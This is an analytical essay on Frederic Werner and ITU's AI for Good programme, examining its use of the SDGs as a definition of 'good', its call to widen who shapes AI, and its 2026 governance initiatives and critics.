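Werner gave his shortest definition of AI for Good in an interview at a festival in Cannes in early 2023, which Pizzuto wrote up in *Frederic Werner talks AI for Good*. He said the goal is to find uses of AI that already work, apply them to the SDGs and spread them worldwide. He defends this with one argument about what "good" means and another about who should have a say.

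### The SDGs as a definition of good

When Huawei's interviewer asked how AI could be good for everyone and not just a select few, Werner said they could argue about it all day, because what is good for one person, culture or country may not be good for another. But he said the SDGs already provide a framework that is "implementable and measurable". In Cannes he added that 193 countries had agreed to the goals, and called them "a kind of lighthouse" for ITU and for people who come to it for guidance.

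This is a sensible position for a UN official, who has no authority to define the good himself. It also claims fairly little, because governments have agreed on the SDGs, even if philosophers might not. The "measurable" part is weaker. In her opening speech that July, published by ITU, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General since 2023, said that only 12% of the SDG targets were on track. That figure measures the world's progress and doesn't show how much AI has contributed.

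Pizzuto's article also cites what it calls a recent mapping, which found that AI could help with 134 of the targets and hinder 59. *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2020) is the source of these numbers. The researchers looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target, rather than measuring its effects themselves, and experts then agreed on a verdict. They defined AI broadly to include any software that can perceive, predict, make decisions, find patterns, converse or reason.

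AI can help with 134 of the 169 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). Those add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups. One is the target on extreme poverty. Satellite images can help to find poor areas, but AI may also deepen inequality by raising the qualifications that employers ask for.

The researchers then gave less weight to evidence that was poorly suited to the question, which lowered the shares:

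| Group of goals | Targets | AI could help | AI could hinder | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 77% and 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 55% and 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 85% and 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% and 23% |

The negative share fell proportionally more, but Vinuesa and colleagues suspected that AI research, which relies on quantitative methods, is biased towards positive effects, and they did not conclude that the harms were less real. They also warned that many of the encouraging studies were done in laboratories with small datasets or prototypes.

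Pizzuto's article lists some of the harms and then says there are "still more positive use cases". The study can't support that as an overall judgment of AI, because it counts each target once, however large or small the effect. It also dates from January 2020, almost three years before the public began using generative AI.

Later evidence suggests a large gap between what AI could do for the goals and what people use it for. Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target on poverty, water and energy. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact* found no use with a direct effect on those three goals, or on gender equality or life on land. It linked 44.4% of the uses it found to industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27.2% to health. This count may miss indirect effects, since a better harvest or a new job also reduces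 poverty.

The SDGs are also not ranked, so they don't settle what to do when one goal conflicts with another. A large data centre might serve a health project but use enough electricity to set back the climate goal. Advanced farm machinery may increase harvests while small farmers who can't afford it fall further behind. Werner did not tell Huawei who should decide in such cases. In practice, ITU and its partners decide when they choose which projects to put on stage.

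The SDGs also expire in 2030. Werner's argument depends on an agreement between governments, so it will need a new agreement after that. *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (Goh and Vinuesa, 2021) supports adding an 18th goal on digital technologies.

AI for Good's wording has moved away from the SDGs. On its 2023 summit page, AI for Good said it aimed to identify practical applications, scale them up and accelerate progress towards the SDGs. In November 2026, the mission text on its website referred to applications that "solve global challenges". The description of the start-up competition has changed in the same way, and the summit now connects innovators with "problem owners to advance the global challenges". The website gives no reason for the change, and Werner's biography there still mentions the SDGs. But the new wording weakens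 his first argument, because governments agreed on 169 targets for the SDGs and there is no such list of "global challenges".

### "Too important to leave to the experts"

Werner's second argument is that AI is too important to leave to the experts. He has repeated this slogan for years, including to GZERO Media in 2025 and on a podcast in New Delhi in early 2026. The American Bazaar's article on the podcast presented it as his own "clear and striking" message. Werner was more modest with Huawei, where he said that "even the experts would say" it.

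Werner reasons that AI has become a geopolitical, economic and cultural matter as well as a technical one, so technical knowledge alone doesn't entitle anyone to decide how the world should use it. He wants companies, universities, governments and charities in the discussion, along with artists and athletes. His more practical reason is that an application that works well in a demonstration may fail for older people, for people with darker skin or disabilities, or in places without reliable electricity. He thinks the technology industry has tended to build first and leave such problems for later. Peter Norvig's story of the paper certificates, at the first summit, shows what engineers can miss.

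The argument is convincing as a reason to invite more people. It is much less useful for deciding how much influence they should have once they arrive, or what should happen when they disagree. Werner is optimistic about such disagreements. He told Huawei that there were more than 700 sets of guidelines on AI governance, and that Europe leaned towards consumer protection while the United States preferred a freer market. But he saw more in common than in dispute, and said that nobody wants unethical AI or unsafe self-driving cars. That is true, but people still disagree about how safe a car must be and who should pay when it crashes.

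He also compared regulation to technical standards, which stifle innovation if set too early and may come after the damage is done if set too late. He did not say which was the greater danger for AI.

### From applications to AI agents

In Cannes, Werner looked back on five years that Pizzuto summarised as a shift from fear of machines taking over to finding out what AI is good for. The fear returned within months, and at the July 2023 summit Bogdan-Martin said that generative AI had "shocked the world" and asked whether AI would help humanity or destroy it. She described three possible futures. AI could help meet the SDGs, it could go unchecked and cause unemployment, disinformation and unrest, or it could bring breakthroughs that mostly benefited rich countries. She asked participants to work out what regulations and "guardrails" the world needed.

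Bogdan-Martin also told them, "We've spent the last six years preparing for this very moment." Werner was more candid later that year, telling Huawei that no one could have anticipated generative AI or its effect on the world. Bogdan-Martin was partly right, because ITU had built up contacts and working groups that were useful whatever the technology. But the programme had concentrated on uses such as satellite images, medical diagnosis and mobile networks, and there is little sign that it had prepared for chatbots. Werner's "no one" is also too strong, because Jürgen Schmidhuber told the first summit in 2017 that machines would soon outsmart people, though he did not predict what form they would take.

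In *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025), ITU said that governance, standards and skills would be "in focus". It set aside the third day for a dialogue on governance and the fourth for technical standards. The summit still had more than 100 demonstrations of AI in health, education and other fields, so the new subjects were added to the old ones rather than replacing them. ITU also promoted the summit with a press release on AI agents.

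The following summer brought three new bodies or meetings.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the main part of the summit. The General Assembly convened it, and ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, coordinated it, according to ITU (2026). Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described two days of talks between governments, companies, academics and civil society on how to regulate AI when it was changing faster than the rules. In her keynote the next morning, *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said leaders from more than 160 countries had taken part. The Dialogue is separate from the summit, which ITU organises with partners and sponsors, although the two shared a venue and much of an audience. Unlike the summit, the Dialogue has a General Assembly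 mandate for governments to discuss rules.

The AI for Good Global Commission began work at about the same time. Davison (2026), in *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission*, reported that it had more than 40 members and aimed to find "practical pathways" to strengthen trust in AI, widen access and solve real problems. Its first co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, with Bogdan-Martin as vice-chair, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*. Choosing Benioff fits Werner's wish to involve business, but it also means that the head of a company that sells AI will help lead a body that will advise on how far people should trust it.

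On 9 July, ITU used the summit to launch a group with a narrower task, the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. The concern, as Constantin (2026) explained in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, is that an agent that can handle a person's appointments or business can also impersonate people and take decisions that nobody authorised. The group will look for ways to recognise agents, keep them within limits and hold them answerable to the people they act for. Davison (2026), in *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*, added that this should apply throughout an agent's life, not just before release. ITU has real technical experience with digital identity, but like its other focus groups, this one can only do preparatory work for standards, and agents are already in wide use.

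### Did AI for Good hold steady?

Cartwright reports that Werner, while attending India's AI summit in New Delhi, said the focus of the wider AI debate had shifted. Werner said safety had dominated "in the early days", when governments at the UK's AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risks. The emphasis then moved to innovation, investment and competitiveness at the later summits in South Korea and France, and was now turning to impact in India and Africa. He said AI for Good had "tried to remain steady" and concentrate on practical solutions.

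This is a fair history of the summits that governments have hosted since 2023. But the UK summit took place in November 2023, more than six years after the first meeting in Geneva, so it belongs only to the early days of the government series. Safety was part of AI for Good from the start. In 2017 the Geneva organisers put applications and safety side by side, and Stuart Russell spent much of his talk on dangers.

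The summit has always shown practical applications, and Werner's description of its purpose has hardly changed. "The wind may shift," he told GZERO Media in 2025, "but our mission stays the same". The programme, however, has changed a good deal, largely in response to the same events that changed the other summits. Visitors spent a day designing projects in 2018, and by 2025 they could spend one day on governance and another on standards.

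Werner also called the debate a pendulum, and it soon swung back towards safety. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Participants also wanted shared computing power for poorer countries, so the agenda included access to AI as well as safety. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly,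 compared with three in 2017.

### His views in 2026

Werner now talks most about the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. He thinks discussions of AI too often consider only the United States, China and Europe. His favourite example is mobile money. Kenya built a world-leading payment system without first building a dense network of bank branches. AI might let countries skip stages in the same way, but Cartwright quotes him saying on the New Delhi podcast that it "won't happen automatically". People also need skills, standards and safeguards.

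Communities may not need the largest AI models. In July 2026 Werner told GZERO Media that smaller technologies such as edge AI, which runs on a local device rather than in a distant data centre, could bring health care, teaching, translation and disaster warnings directly to them. Edge AI would suit places with poor connections, although someone still has to pay for the devices and collect data in local languages. Werner also said that optimism about AI was growing in many developing countries while scepticism rose in Europe and North America.

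On the podcast, Werner supported open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and adapt, as a way for countries to avoid depending on a few foreign companies. He accepted that it brings dangers and called for a balance between openness and security. A panel speaker at his 2025 summit put the danger much more strongly, comparing the release of powerful models for anyone to download to handing out blueprints for an atom bomb. The comparison appears in a participant's notes in the Stimson Center's *AI for Good Global Perspectives July 2025 Summit*. The two views may be compatible, because a small model that translates for a village clinic is very different from the systems that worried the panel. But that depends on which models are considered too dangerous to release, and Werner has not proposed where to draw that line.

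Werner says he has two "brains" about jobs, one positive and one practical. On the positive side, he sees new industries and urges people to create things that did not exist before, instead of producing the same reports faster. His practical concerns are that new graduates face a harder job market and that women's jobs are at particular risk in developing countries. He proposes education as the remedy. According to The American Bazaar, he called the shortage of AI skills "probably the most urgent thing" for world leaders to think about.

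That priority is revealing, given that other people were warning about the loss of human control at the time. In Cartwright's account, existential risk comes up only as a topic governments had discussed in Britain, and Werner neither endorses nor dismisses the worry. He takes other harms seriously, including bias, loss of privacy and unemployment. In Cannes he also predicted that AI would probably be the most transformational event in history, and he wanted guardrails for it.

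Werner explained how he balances AI's promise against its dangers most clearly in a July 2026 interview, where he used the motto "Where you look is where you go" to urge governments and companies to invest in useful applications and not focus only on the risks. This is reasonable advice for deciding what to fund, but it works less well for safety, where someone has to keep paying attention to the risks. The interview was also a friendly setting for the message, since GZERO Media presented it in partnership with Microsoft, one of the summit's main sponsors.

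Bogdan-Martin has been more direct about catastrophe, and her emphasis has shifted. In 2025 she said the biggest risk was not AI eliminating the human race but "the race to embed AI everywhere, without sufficient understanding" (UN News, 2025). A year later, in GZERO Media's *Building a safer more equitable AI future*, she said that both the warnings and the opportunities were real. Werner himself rarely warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but ITU's speaker list for 2026 included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy, who have all done so.

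### "Good for whom?"

Björn Ulvaeus, a co-founder of ABBA and president of CISAC, an international body for authors' societies, challenged the summit's name at the 2026 event, saying it contains the question "Good for whom?" He answered that a technology is good when it does not erase the people whose work made it possible, and when they consent to it and share in what it creates.

Ulvaeus represents people with a financial interest in the answer, but his objection is serious, and Salil Shetty of Amnesty International had asked almost the same thing in 2017. Werner usually replies by pointing to the SDGs, which only partly addresses it. A map of poverty or a better diagnosis clearly serves one of the goals, but the goals offer no such guidance on whether a company may train a music generator on songs without asking the songwriters. That question was relevant at the summit, where the advertised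 speakers included the heads of Udio, which makes an AI music generator, and Stability AI, as well as a senior executive from Universal Music. To its credit, ITU invited both sides and now publishes Ulvaeus's challenge on its website.

Before ITU's member states met in Doha in November 2026 to set its plans, Australia proposed more transparency, sounder long-term finances and closer supervision by ITU's Council for AI for Good. The United States opposed a larger role for ITU in regulating AI. Kim Eun-ju, who held senior posts at ITU from 2000 to 2025, described these positions in a Korean newspaper column, *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (2026). She argued that the more a project such as AI for Good serves ITU's public image, the more carefully the Council should check its costs, results and connection to the agency's core work.

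ITU can reply that it already reports to the Council and publishes what sponsors pay. Kim would probably answer that reporting is not the same as verification. She cited an external audit that found weak links between ITU's goals, its spending and its reported results, though the audit covered the whole agency, not AI for Good specifically. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that 179 member states took part in the conference, which ended with agreements on AI among other subjects. For Kim, the main choice was whether ITU should concentrate on telecommunications standards and training for developing countries or expand into general AI policy, where it would risk duplicating other organisations' work.
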